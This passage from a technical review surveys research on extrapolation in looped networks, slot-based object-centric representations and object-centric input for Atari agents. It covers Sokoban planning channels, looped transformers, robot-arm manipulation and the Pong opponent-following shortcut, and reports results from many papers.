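*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains why extra time didn't help. The network's state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, the numbers represent planned moves. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

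The network builds a plan by extending paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it, making room for another route. If two routes compete, the one with higher values suppresses the other. The network usually ends up with the shorter route because shorter routes connect first. But when Taufeeque and colleagues gave it two unfinished routes of lengths 7 and 13, each two squares from completion, it ended up with the longer one.

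In large levels, the values shrink as a path gets longer, and the original network couldn't extend a plan beyond 10 to 15 squares. As a rough illustration, suppose each new square has 0.8 times the value of the one before. After 15 squares, 3.5% of the original value is left. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 would raise the factor from 0.8 to 0.96, leaving 54% after 15 squares.

Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the agent's state-update weights by 1.2 without retraining it. The agent then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25, and a 40 × 40 version of a level it had previously solved at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30. The plans still faded on much larger levels.

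A larger multiplier isn't a reliable solution. In the illustration above, a multiplier of 1.4 gives a factor of 1.12, so values would grow with distance. Taufeeque and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what 1.4 did. In their main text, they say it let the network solve a 40 × 40 level, but in their appendix, they attribute that result to 1.2 and show the network at 1.4 stuck on a wrong path, with its other values changing chaotically.

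### Too few passes or too many

A looped transformer applies the same block of attention layers repeatedly. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically when more passes through the block help. Their network has to decide whether a path connects each pair of nodes in a graph.

The input is a matrix P that describes one step of a random walk on the graph, in which the walker often stays where it is. Each pass cubes this matrix, so t passes simulate 3ᵗ steps. With suitable starting weights, everything the block learns reduces to one number, γ, and the state after t passes is

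H_t = E + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) · (P^(3ᵗ) − E).

E is a matrix whose entries are all equal, so it contains no information about the graph. If γ were exactly 1, the network would simulate the walk perfectly. But training usually gives a value slightly below 1, because the walk hasn't fully spread out after the number of passes used in training, and shrinking the graph-dependent part a little reduces the remaining error.

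The effect of that small compromise grows with each pass. If γ is 0.999, the graph-dependent part keeps 99% of its size after three passes, 69% after six and 4% after eight. As it shrinks, all pairs of nodes start to look equally connected, and the network predicts paths that don't exist.

Yang and colleagues trained the block with three passes on separate chains of four nodes, then tested it on two separate chains of 16 nodes each. Three passes simulate 27 steps, in which a random walker typically gets about four nodes away. Six passes simulate 729 steps, enough to cross the longer chain. The network labelled every pair correctly with six passes, but it missed real connections with too few and added false ones with too many.

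Training with more passes leaves less error to compensate for, which brings γ closer to 1 and widens the useful range. It can also make training much harder. If γ starts at 0.96, the graph-dependent part begins at about 20% of full size with four passes but less than a millionth with six, so the weights get almost no training signal. Networks trained with up to four passes learned well from this starting value, while those trained with six or eight barely improved. With ten times as much computation, six passes also worked, but eight still didn't. Starting γ closer to 1 let all of these networks learn without the extra computation, although they were also better before training.

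The theory covers a simplified attention layer without softmax, so the exact limits may not apply to ordinary transformers.

### Which design choices make extra passes useful?

*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) compared small looped transformers with and without input injection. One task was prefix sums, a running calculation over a string of bits. The networks were trained on 32-bit strings and tested on 512-bit strings. Every version without input injection scored 0%, while the best versions with it scored nearly 100%.

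Labovich proves that without input injection, a looped network almost always has only a fixed set of isolated states in which it can settle. The input can affect which state the network reaches, but can't create new ones. What the network learns about these states at 32 bits is largely useless at 512 bits, where the states have a different size.

Normalizing the state after each pass, which keeps its numbers from growing without limit, also helped on some tasks. The best network with normalization beat the best one without it by 13 percentage points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess. The test problems were harder than the training problems, but the boards were the same size, so these gains aren't evidence that normalization helps networks solve larger problems. On prefix sums, where the size did change, the best networks did equally well with and without normalization.

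Labovich judges a network by whether it settles at a correct fixed point, because only a network that does so can run indefinitely without getting worse. But DT-Net can succeed without settling. Knutson and colleagues found that its state alternated between two points on 98 of 100 mazes of size 59 × 59, yet it solved every test maze of that size. PI-Net always settled but still got some large mazes wrong.

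Settling does make it easier to decide when to stop. A common rule ends the computation once the state has almost stopped changing, which never happens if it alternates between two points. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, use this rule in a looped transformer called FPRM, with a correction for oscillation. They replace the state z with a mixture of the old and new values:

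z ← ηT(z, d) + (1 − η)z.

If T turns an offset e from the fixed point into −e, repeatedly applying T makes the state jump back and forth forever. With η = 0.5, the new offset is −0.5e + 0.5e = 0, so the state reaches the fixed point in one step. FPRM lowers η whenever progress towards a fixed point stalls.

FPRM also normalizes each layer's input instead of its output, and uses learned scaling factors to keep the state from growing. On sudoku, it kept improving for almost twice as many layers of computation as a version that normalized the output. Long computations can therefore be useful without normalizing after each pass.

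### Harder puzzles and longer sequences

FPRM solved 94.2% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme and 87.0% in Maze-Hard. The published scores for the Tiny Reasoning Model (TRM), an earlier looped transformer of the same size, are 74.7% and 85.3%. These benchmarks measure how well a network solves difficult puzzles, not whether it can solve larger ones than it trained on.

Movahedi and colleagues tested sequence length separately. They gave the network a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, and it had to work out their combined effect. They trained it on sequences of 32 rearrangements and tested it on sequences of 128. The task has two versions, which allow different rearrangements.

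| Network | Even permutations only | All permutations |
|---|---|---|
| TRM | 45.8% | 39.4% |
| TRM with a small convolution | 91.4% | 97.2% |
| FPRM | 98.1% | 98.8% |

FPRM did best, and its computation increased smoothly with sequence length. But adding a small convolution to TRM closed most of the gap. The convolution combines each item with the ones just before it, and that kind of left-to-right update can solve the task. When TRM also used its learned stopping rule, its score on even permutations fell from 91.4% to 65.3%, even though it ran for longer on longer sequences.

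## Does dividing an image into objects help with new combinations and numbers?

A relational network needs a list of objects, but a camera supplies only a grid of pixels. Slot attention is the best-known way to learn to produce such a list without labels. Agents that take slots or similar object vectors as input can handle somewhat more objects than they trained with. They do much better than other agents on tasks that require comparing objects, but little or no better on many other tasks. In the best-controlled comparison so far, which tested question answering about images rather than agents, slots helped most when the network that processed them was small or had little training data.

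### How slots compete for an image

A slot is one vector in a learned object-centric representation, and ideally it describes one object. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced a procedure that fills K slots from an image.

1. Convolutional layers turn the image into N feature vectors, one for each location, and the network adds information about where each location is.
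2. The slots start as K random vectors from a single learned distribution.
3. The network computes scores as in self-attention, except that the queries come from the slots and the keys and values from the features. Mᵢⱼ is the score between feature i and slot j.
4. A softmax over the slots turns the scores into weights: aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ).
5. Slot j receives the weighted mean of the values, Σᵢ aᵢⱼvᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ. A small recurrent network, the same for every slot, combines this mean with the slot's old contents.
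6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, three times in the original experiments.

Step 4 is the main difference from ordinary attention. Each feature's weights across the slots sum to one, so one slot can gain weight on a feature only if other slots lose it. In ordinary attention, the softmax runs over the features, so two slots could both put all their weight on the same feature.

A small example shows why the repetition matters. Suppose half the features are red, with value +1, and half are green, with value −1. Two slots start at 0.2 and −0.1. Each score is four times the product of slot and feature, and each slot becomes its weighted mean. The first slot gets 77% of the weight of every red feature in the first round, 99% in the second and over 99.9% in the third, while the second slot gets the same percentages for the green features. The starting values are random because slots that started at the same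 value would stay identical.

Training determines how the slots divide an image. A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask, and the masks set how much each picture contributes to each pixel of the combined picture. Training adjusts all the weights so that the combined picture matches the original image.

Locatello and colleagues' slot attention model scored 98.8 for segmentation on scenes of up to six simple objects, on a scale where 0 is random grouping and 100 is perfect. Replacing slot attention with a fully connected network lowered the score to 60.4. All slots share the same weights, so the designer can add slots after training. With 11 slots instead of 7, segmentation remained strong on scenes of up to ten objects, and extra rounds of competition helped more on these scenes than on the smaller ones.

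### Too few slots or too many

If objects outnumber slots, the network can't simply leave one out, because the softmax assigns every feature's full weight to some slot. At least one slot then has to describe parts of two objects. Suppose a slot averages a red key and a green box, and stores colour and kind as separate numbers. A green key and a red box have exactly the same average. This is the problem that Fodor and Pylyshyn raised about "John loves Mary", now inside a single slot. (Real slots can hold more than such an average, so some of the information may survive.)

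Spare slots are less of a problem in simple scenes. Locatello and colleagues found that the network learned to leave them empty except for some of the background. But the procedure doesn't require one slot per object, and in one of five training runs on Tetris-like shapes, the network divided the image into stripes instead.

A network may also split one object between two slots. An agent that has to find the only object without a duplicate could then mistake one key for a pair.

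### Finding the odd one out

Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents four tasks with coloured shapes on a flat background. In the first, the agent had to reach a blue square without touching other objects. In the second, it had to push the square to a goal. In the last two, it had to find the object that differed from all the others, either as a whole or in one property, such as being the only triangle.

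The slot encoders learned from a million random scenes before the agents began training. Most of the agents in the table, including both slot-based ones, used a transformer to combine their inputs. SLATE is a variant of slot attention with a more powerful decoder.

| Input to the policy | Reach the square | Push the square | Odd object | Odd property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slots from SLATE | 98.5% | 78.7% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
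| Slots from slot attention | 98.3% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 94.7% |
| Convolutional, one vector | 98.7% | 78.4% | 22.5% | 23.2% |
| Convolutional, grid of vectors | 97.6% | 29.1% | 19.2% | 18.9% |
| Exact object properties | 97.4% | 79.5% | 97.3% | 96.8% |

Slots made no difference to how well agents reached the square, and agents with one kind of slot failed completely at pushing it. On the last two tasks, which usually had four objects, the convolutional agents did no better than guessing. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, since an agent with a pretrained encoder that represented the image as a grid of patches also scored about 22%.

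The grid agent resembles the relational agent that did well in Box-World, where the agent also has to match keys to locks. But the Box-World agents trained for at least 200 million steps and the agents here trained for two million, so the grid agent might have learned the comparisons with more training.

The SLATE agent still found the odd object at least 91% of the time when the number of objects changed from four to anywhere between three and six. The convolutional agents had never learned this task, so they can't serve as a comparison. Both had learned to reach the square, however. When Yoon and colleagues raised the number of distractors in that task from three to five, the SLATE agent succeeded 90.7% of the time and the convolutional agent 91.0%. Slots therefore helped the agent learn to compare objects, but these results give no sign that they helped it handle larger numbers.

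New colours were harder. With two unfamiliar colours, the SLATE agent's success rate at finding the odd object fell from 95% to 65%, and the ordinary slot-attention agent's fell from 94% to 38%. An agent that received the objects' exact properties did even worse, at 18%, because its input gave each colour as an arbitrary number and it had no way to interpret the new numbers.

Two tests suggest that the problem was in the policy, not the slots. When the agent had trained on a task's colours and shapes but SLATE hadn't, the agent found the odd object 96% of the time, so SLATE could evidently separate objects that were new to it. When SLATE had trained on the colours but the agent hadn't, the agent found the odd property only 57% of the time, compared with 59% when the colours were new to both. The policy had apparently learned to compare the particular colours it trained on, rather than to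 judge whether any two colours match.

Slots also need a network that can relate them to each other. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the transformer with a fully connected network, success at finding the odd object fell from 98% to 24%. With Deep Sets, which sums over the slots without first comparing them, success at finding the odd property was 51%.

### From three cubes to twelve

In *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to push cubes to the positions shown in a goal image. They used particles instead of slots, each describing a small region of the image by its position, size, depth, transparency and appearance. A transformer policy takes as input the particles of the current image and the goal image from two cameras, and it has to learn which particles belong together. An agent that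 compressed each image into a single vector learned to push one cube but never learned to push two.

The policy's ability to relate objects mattered when cubes got in one another's way. When the goals were next to each other and the policy received exact positions as input, it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 72% for an earlier method that moves one cube at a time without regard to the others. With images as input, the new policy succeeded 71% of the time. These results agree with the earlier robot-arm experiments by Zhou and colleagues, in which self-attention often beat Deep Sets once the cubes could collide.

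After training with three cubes, the agent could push up to six, though its return fell in a roughly straight line as cubes were added. Haramati and colleagues relate this to a theorem. Suppose the best achievable return is an average over objects, each contributing an attention-weighted mean, and the network has the same form. Suppose also that with up to M objects its error is below ε and every attention weight is within δ of the correct one. With M + k objects, the error is then at most

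3ε + (3(M + k) + 2)δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. The bound grows linearly with k, but it holds only for k up to M − 1, so training with three cubes covers five and not six. It is also loose. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ). With five cubes, the bound is below that limit only if δ is less than 1/17, meaning that every attention weight is correct to within about 0.06.

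The encoder's task was easier than the policy's, because Haramati and colleagues had trained the encoder on images of six cubes. Their most striking demonstration used 12 cubes, more than either was trained on. Given a goal image with three cubes of different colours, the agent gathered the 12 cubes by colour around the three positions. Sorting is more forgiving than the original task, since no cube has its own assigned position. *EC-Diffuser* (Qi, Haramati and colleagues, 2025) later applied a policy trained with three objects to new colours and to star-shaped and rectangular objects, without further training.

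### Attending to features instead of objects

An agent may be able to benefit from the object structure of its tasks without representing each object as a separate vector. In *Feature-Attending Recurrent Modules for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Carvalho, Lampinen and colleagues (2021) built an agent called FARM that has no slots. Its memory consists of several small recurrent modules. On each step, every module gives each visual feature a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the feature by that weight everywhere in the image. For example, one module might keep features that respond to leftward motion and suppress those that respond to colour. Spatial attention, the usual alternative, selects locations and averages the features there.

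Carvalho and colleagues compared FARM with an agent that had one ordinary recurrent memory and with two agents that used spatial attention. The evidence is much stronger in some of the three environments than in others.

In Ballet, the agent watches dancers perform one after another, then has to walk to the one whose dance matches an instruction. Training had two or four dancers and the test had eight. Only FARM did better than chance, but the other agents had also failed in training, so the test doesn't measure how well they generalize.

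In a simulated 3D room, the agent had to place one object on another. Some pairs of objects appeared in training only in a small, empty room and were then tested in a larger room with four distractors. FARM succeeded 60% of the time on one group of these pairs and 80% on the other. The agents with spatial attention learned more slowly than the agent with ordinary memory.

KeyBox is the clearest test of size extrapolation. The agent must walk down a hallway to fetch the key whose colour matches a box at the start. Training used hallways of one to ten sections, and the tests used 20 and 30. In crowded hallways, FARM's success rate was about 20 points above one spatial-attention agent and 30 above the other. In hallways with more open space, it was no better than the first agent at 30 sections. Dividing the memory into four or eight modules beat one large module with the same number of weights,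 so part of the gain came from dividing the memory rather than from how the agent processed the image.

Carvalho and colleagues didn't compare FARM with an agent that uses slots, so their results show that these gains are possible without slots, but not which approach is better. FARM also has a weakness that slots avoid. After selecting features, it uses separate weights for each position in the image, so what it learns about a key on the left may not carry over to a key on the right.

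### A robot arm among unfamiliar distractors

Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, compared slots with R3M and DINO, two encoders that describe the whole image. Other researchers had trained R3M on video for use in robotics, while DINO is a general vision network. A policy learned each of three tasks by imitating 2,000 demonstrations, with each encoder's weights fixed.

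| Change from training | R3M, pushing a cube | Slots, pushing a cube | Slots, picking up a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 69% | 56% |
| New distractor colours | 26% | 55% | 44% |
| New background colours | 70% | 60% | 48% |
| New distractor sizes | 76% | 56% | 51% |

With new distractor colours, the slot agent retained 80% of its success at pushing and the R3M agent 30%, as one would expect if slots keep the distractors separate from the red cube that matters. But with new distractor sizes, the R3M agent retained 86% and the slot agent 81%. The R3M agent also had the higher success rate under two of the three changes.

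R3M never managed to pick up the cube and place it, and DINO never completed any of the tasks. But only the slot encoder had trained on images from these tasks, so the other two may have failed more because the images were unfamiliar than because they lacked slots. All three failed the third task, dropping the cube into a bin. The slot agent carried the cube to the right place but hovered there without letting go. Chapin and colleagues suspect this happened because the cube already appeared to be in the bin from the single front camera.

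### New combinations under matched conditions

In most of these experiments, the slot agent and the agent it is compared with differ in several ways. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) removed many of those differences by testing question answering instead of action. They started from DINOv2, a widely used vision network that represents an image with 256 vectors, one per patch. For the slot version, slot attention compressed those vectors into seven slots. A transformer then answered questions such as how many objects had a given shape.

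The images came from three artificial worlds, including CLEVRTex, where shape, size and material combine into 192 possible objects. Kapl and colleagues reserved 20% of these combinations for the test and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of all combinations, which they call the easy, medium and hard splits. In Super-CLEVR, another of the worlds, the test became difficult only with much smaller training shares. The test objects were new combinations of properties that had all appeared in training. The table shows the accuracy of slots minus that of DINOv2's own vectors on these new combinations, in percentage points.

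| World | Answering network | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 2 layers | +7.0 | +12.3 | +5.6 |
| Super-CLEVR | 2 layers | −0.3 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| MOVi-C | 2 layers | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| CLEVRTex | 5 layers | −2.9 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Super-CLEVR | 5 layers | −3.5 | −2.2 | +0.4 |
| MOVi-C | 5 layers | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

Slots did better than dense vectors in eight of nine cases when the answering network was small. With a larger network, dense vectors did better on every easy split, and the two were practically equal on the hard ones. Kapl and colleagues found the same pattern with a second vision network, SigLIP2.

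Slots also did better when data was limited. On MOVi-C's easy split, the dense vectors overtook slots only with the larger network and all 40,000 training images. A transformer also needs far more computation to process 256 dense vectors than seven slots. On Super-CLEVR's easy split, the dense vectors needed 1.5 times as much computation to match slots, and with three times as much they scored 3.5 points higher.

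The shorter input doesn't explain all of the slots' advantage. Compressing DINOv2's vectors to seven with an ordinary attention layer gave worse results than slots in 16 of 18 comparisons. Grouping the vectors into seven clusters with a standard, training-free method gave even worse results.

However, even a perfect list of objects didn't solve the problem. When Kapl and colleagues gave the answering network the exact properties of every object in CLEVRTex, its accuracy was almost 100% after training on the easy split but only about 80% after training on the hard one. This matches the failure of the odd-one-out agents with new colours. The network that reads the objects also has to learn rules that don't depend on the combinations it has seen. The variety of training objects made a larger difference than the choice of encoder, since going from the easy to the hard split lowered the larger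 network's accuracy by about 30 points with dense vectors and 27 with slots.

The results give some reason to expect slots to help agents. Reinforcement learning often supplies only one reward at the end of an episode, so a policy gets much less information from each image than a network that receives the right answers to 42 questions about it. This is closer to the conditions in which slots did better. Consistent with this, the agents that used slots found the odd object within two million steps, while the others were still guessing.

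These results may not carry over to agents. A wrong answer about one image has no effect on the next, whereas an agent's mistake can take it into situations it has never seen. An agent also has to keep track of the same object from one image to the next, which these questions don't test. The reduction in computation applies only to the answering network, so a robot with this slot encoder would still have to run DINOv2 on every image. Kapl and colleagues also trained the slots, but not DINOv2, on images from each world, and some of the slots' lead may come from that extra training.

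### Do cleaner slots lead to better control?

Researchers usually choose slot encoders by how well the slots match the true outlines of objects. Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues tested whether a closer match leads to better control in *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026). Their agent has a world model, a network that predicts how the slots will change after an action. To choose its actions, the agent simulates hundreds of possible action sequences and looks for one whose final predicted slots are closest to those of a goal image.

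This method depends on each slot consistently representing the same object. If the first slot represents a block in the prediction but the background in the goal image, the distance between them is meaningless unless the planner first matches the corresponding slots.

Nazirjonov and colleagues took slot encoders from successive stages of one training run and built the same kind of world model on each. On the main task, PushT, in which a disc has to push a T-shaped block into a given position, planning success rose with segmentation quality, with a correlation of 0.96. The later encoders had also trained for longer, so better segmentation may not be the only cause. On a second task, in which a robot arm moves a cube, success stopped improving early. The segmentation score there depends mostly on the large arm, so it is a poor measure of whether the small cube has its own slot.

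The agent could often succeed without good segmentation. An older encoder, VideoSAUR, visibly split objects between slots and mixed them with the background, but the agent still succeeded 74.7% of the time, compared with 84.7% with the better encoder. The success rate with VideoSAUR rose to 85.3% when the world model also received the agent's own position and was trained to predict hidden slots from visible ones. The same additions didn't help with the better encoder.

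Yoon and colleagues had found the opposite relationship between segmentation and control. SLATE had the lowest segmentation scores of their four slot encoders, but its agents did best overall. The two results are compatible because all four encoders segmented well, scoring between 0.91 and 0.94 out of 1. Poor segmentation seems to limit an agent, but improving segmentation that is already good seems to make little difference. In a robot task, SLATE sometimes split objects between slots and captured the robot's finger inaccurately, but its agent still learned faster and succeeded more often than agents without slots.

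Nazirjonov and colleagues tested how robust three world models were to new colours, sizes and shapes. One used slots built on pretrained DINO features, one used DINO's patch vectors directly, and one learned to compress the whole image into a single vector. When objects changed colour on PushT, the slot model kept the highest success rate, the patch model's fell moderately, and the single-vector model's collapsed. On the cube task, the slot and patch models were about equally robust. The pretrained features therefore seem to account for most of the robustness, with slots adding a little at most. Even that is uncertain, because the slot model used a newer version of DINO than the patch model.

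Changing the background colour on PushT hurt all three models. *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (Dittadi et al., 2022) had reported a similar contrast when testing how well networks could read objects' properties from slots. Slots were generally robust when a single object had an unfamiliar colour, texture or shape, but results varied widely between models when the change affected the whole scene, as cropping does.

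Control with a world model requires predicting how objects move as well as reading their properties. All three world models failed on PushT when an object's shape changed, because a block of a different shape moves differently when the disc pushes it. A slot can isolate an L-shaped block, but a world model trained only on a T still has to predict how the L will turn.

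## Why do agents given exact object positions still fail when a game changes slightly?

In an Atari game, researchers can read every object's exact position from the console's memory. Yet agents given these positions still fail many slightly altered games. One reason is that the agent may have learned to follow the wrong object, whose position happened to indicate the right action throughout training. Another is that positions are usually measured from a corner of the screen, so the agent has to relearn the same response for every place where a situation can occur. Measuring positions from the player works much better, though it doesn't help in an unfamiliar maze.

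### Simplified Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues altered Atari games, mostly to make them easier, using HackAtari, a tool that changes values in the simulated console's memory. Human players coped with the changes much better than the agents did. On the human-normalized scale, where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, six kinds of agent that learned from pixels lost between 0.5 and 1.4 on average. Four kinds that received objects in some form lost between 0.2 and 0.7, although the drop also depends on how high the agent started.

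These averages don't show which changes object-based input helps with. *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues) compared four kinds of input on the same changes. The first was the ordinary game image, and the second was a list of the objects' exact positions and other attributes, such as size. The other two were images with everything outside the objects blacked out. Object masks keep each object's appearance, while binary masks replace each object with a plain block. All the agents trained on the original games, and the table shows their scores before and after each change.

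| Change | Pixels | Object list | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: new colours | 91 → 3 | 86 → 90 | 93 → 45 | 93 → 94 |
| Breakout: red paddle | 153 → 8 | 34 → 45 | 218 → 18 | 214 → 229 |
| Freeway: black cars | 32 → 23 | 32 → 31 | 33 → 22 | 33 → 33 |
| Boxing: players swap places | 91 → 57 | 86 → 36 | 93 → −6 | 93 → 41 |
| Frostbite: ice stops moving | 294 → 61 | 253 → 155 | 283 → 83 | 272 → 100 |
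| Ms. Pac-Man: second maze | 3,073 → 366 | 2,579 → 463 | 4,293 → 405 | 4,264 → 546 |
| Pong: opponent stops | 15 → −10 | 18 → −18 | 17 → 9 | 19 → 7 |

Changing the colours didn't hurt agents given the object list or binary masks, because recolouring an object doesn't change its position or size. The object-list agent was already weak at Breakout, though, so its stability there means little. Object masks keep the colours, and agents that used them lost much of their score in all three recoloured games.

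The last four changes affect where things are or how they move, and the object list did not reliably help with these. It helped in Frostbite, but in Pong the agent with the list did even worse than the pixel agent. Results in Boxing varied so much between runs that the ranking of the agents is uncertain.

### Following the opponent's paddle

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's and ranges from −21 to 21. The opponent's paddle moves to meet the ball, so the paddle's height usually indicates the ball's height. An agent can therefore do well by keeping its own paddle level with the opponent's and largely ignoring the ball.

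In the altered game, the opponent stops moving whenever the ball is heading towards the agent. This is a conflict test, because following the ball and following the opponent now require different movements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* ran this test on agents that had all scored a perfect 21 in the original game. The pixel agent fell to −4, and the object-list agent fell to −21, losing every point. The list still contained the ball's exact position at every step, but the policy had learned to rely on something else. The altered game is no harder to learn, since agents trained on it do as well as agents trained on the original.

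Tests on the original game can't reveal the problem. Delfosse and colleagues point out that an agent that relies on the shortcut gets a perfect score and acts consistently. Its importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect its choices, also look sensible.

A second alteration makes the opponent invisible. If the agents ignored the ball entirely, they should fail this test too. The object-list agent did, scoring about −21, but this could also be because its network never received an input with a missing object in training. In later experiments by Derstroff and colleagues, pixel agents averaged 17 both with and without a visible opponent, so they must have been able to follow the ball. The pixel agents that failed when the opponent stopped may also have used both the ball and the opponent as cues, and gone wrong when the two disagreed.

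### What masking the background cures

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* presents a masking method called OCCAM, which uses an object detector to black out everything in the image except the detected objects. The agent keeps its ordinary convolutional network. Besides object and binary masks, the paper tests class masks, which give each type of object its own shade, and planes, which put each type in a separate black-and-white image.

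| Input | Original Pong | Opponent stops | Opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21 | −4 | not reported |
| Object list | 21 | −21 | −21 |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8 | 21 |

Masking clearly weakened the shortcut, but less reliably than the score of 20 suggests. The table gives interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. The plausible range for binary masks was −2 to 20, and object masks averaged only 9 in the other comparison.

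The paper's explanation is that a convolutional network combines nearby parts of an image first. The ball is next to the agent's paddle when the agent has to hit it, while the opponent is on the other side of the screen. This can't be the whole explanation, because the pixel agent has the same kind of network and still failed. Pong's background is also nearly blank, so it isn't obvious why removing it should matter so much.

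Masking can also remove information that the agent needs. In Riverraid, the player flies a plane along a river, and masking hides the banks. The masked agents scored about 8,000 in the original game, slightly more than the pixel agent's 7,849, so they had evidently learned the river's course without seeing it. When the course changed, their scores fell below 3,000, while the pixel agent still scored 6,689. Masking also hides the walls in Ms. Pac-Man. The masked agents outscored the pixel agent in the original maze but lost about 90% of their score in a different one. The pixel agent lost almost as much even though it could see the walls, so seeing the maze isn't enough for an agent trained in only one.

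One compromise is to give the agent both kinds of input. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* that agents given pixels and separate images for each type of object were more robust than agents given only pixels, and needed less experience to learn.

### Measuring positions from the player

Derstroff and colleagues kept the object list but changed how it gives positions. They chose one object as the anchor, usually the player, and subtracted its position and velocity from those of every object:

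Δpᵢ = pᵢ − p_anchor and Δvᵢ = vᵢ − v_anchor.

In Asterix, the player moves between horizontal platforms and collects objects such as cauldrons. Suppose the player is at column 0 on platform 1, written (0, 1), and a cauldron is at (5, 1). In another scene, the player is at (4, 3) and the cauldron is at (9, 3). The absolute coordinates differ, but subtracting the player's position puts the cauldron at (5, 0) in both scenes. An agent given these relative positions doesn't have to learn to go right separately for each place on the screen.

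A transformer and a fully connected network were trained with both kinds of coordinates on 13 Atari games, with five random seeds for each. The table shows the interquartile mean of the human-normalized scores.

| Network | Absolute coordinates | Player-relative coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Fully connected | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A convolutional agent that learned from pixels scored 0.69. Both networks did worse than this when given absolute coordinates, even though they received the exact position of every object, and better when given relative coordinates.

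The transformer gained more partly because it started so low in some games. In Boxing, its average rose from −11 to 90, while the fully connected network scored over 90 with either kind of coordinates. In Asterix, the transformer went from about 11,000 points to 214,000, while the fully connected network stayed near 1,250. With relative coordinates, the fully connected network had the higher average in eight of the 13 games and the transformer in four, so the combined scores of 1.10 and 0.77 exaggerate how consistently the transformer was better.

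The effect was even larger in a simulated game of table football, where relative coordinates were measured from the ball. The transformer with relative coordinates conceded only 73 of 50,000 goals against the same network with absolute coordinates. The absolute-coordinate transformer also scored only 8% of the goals in its games against a fully connected network, so absolute coordinates again hurt the transformer most.

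### Shifted, shuffled and altered games

Derstroff and colleagues then tested the Atari agents, without further training, on three kinds of change. They shifted the whole scene within the frame, shuffled the object list, or altered the game itself with HackAtari. The table shows how much of their performance the agents lost.

| Agent | Shifted scene | Shuffled list | Altered game |
|---|---|---|---|
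| Transformer, absolute | 50% | about 0% | 30% |
| Transformer, relative | about 1% | about 0% | 4% |
| Fully connected, absolute | 44% | 85–93% | 62% |
| Fully connected, relative | 5% | 85–93% | 7% |
| Convolutional, pixels | 88% | not applicable | 7% |

Relative coordinates guarantee the results for shifted scenes. If every object moves by the same amount b, the anchor moves by b too, and

(pᵢ + b) − (p_anchor + b) = pᵢ − p_anchor.

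The network therefore receives the same input as before, and the small losses of 1% and 5% are due to chance. Shuffling the list is a separate problem that depends on whether the network is permutation invariant, not on the coordinates.

The guarantee doesn't cover most of the altered games, since stopping the cars in Freeway or hiding the opponent in Pong isn't a shift. Relative coordinates still helped in both. When the cars stopped, the transformer with absolute coordinates fell from 31 points to 8 and the fully connected network fell from 31 to 0, but with relative coordinates both stayed at 32. This is probably because a gap in the traffic looks the same in every lane when its position is relative to the player, so the agent gets more practice with each situation.

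When the opponent in Pong was made invisible, the fully connected network's score fell from 18 to −19 with absolute coordinates but stayed at 18 with relative ones. So an agent can avoid this failure without a convolutional network's bias toward nearby objects. But Derstroff and colleagues didn't test the version in which a visible opponent stops moving, so their agents might still follow a misleading paddle.

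On another level of Ms. Pac-Man, the two networks with relative coordinates lost over 90% of their score. Knowing exactly where the ghosts are relative to the player isn't enough if the wall layout determines the right move.

### Do pixel agents cope with altered games or not?

The pixel agent lost only 7%, compared with large drops in the earlier studies, and much of the difference comes from which alterations each study used. Derstroff and colleagues tested one alteration in each of ten games, and none was a simple recolouring like the one that cut the pixel agent's Boxing score from 91 to 3. In Pong they hid the opponent, which pixel agents handled well, but pixel agents did badly in the other tests, where the opponent stopped moving.

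Where the two studies changed a game in similar ways, their results mostly agree. In both, pixel agents kept about 12% of their score on another level of Ms. Pac-Man. In Frostbite, they kept 21% when the ice stopped moving and 16% when it was in different places. But after the boxers swapped places, pixel agents averaged 57 in the comparison by Blüml and colleagues and 91 in the one by Derstroff and colleagues. The average of 57 came from only three training runs with widely varying scores, which may explain the difference.

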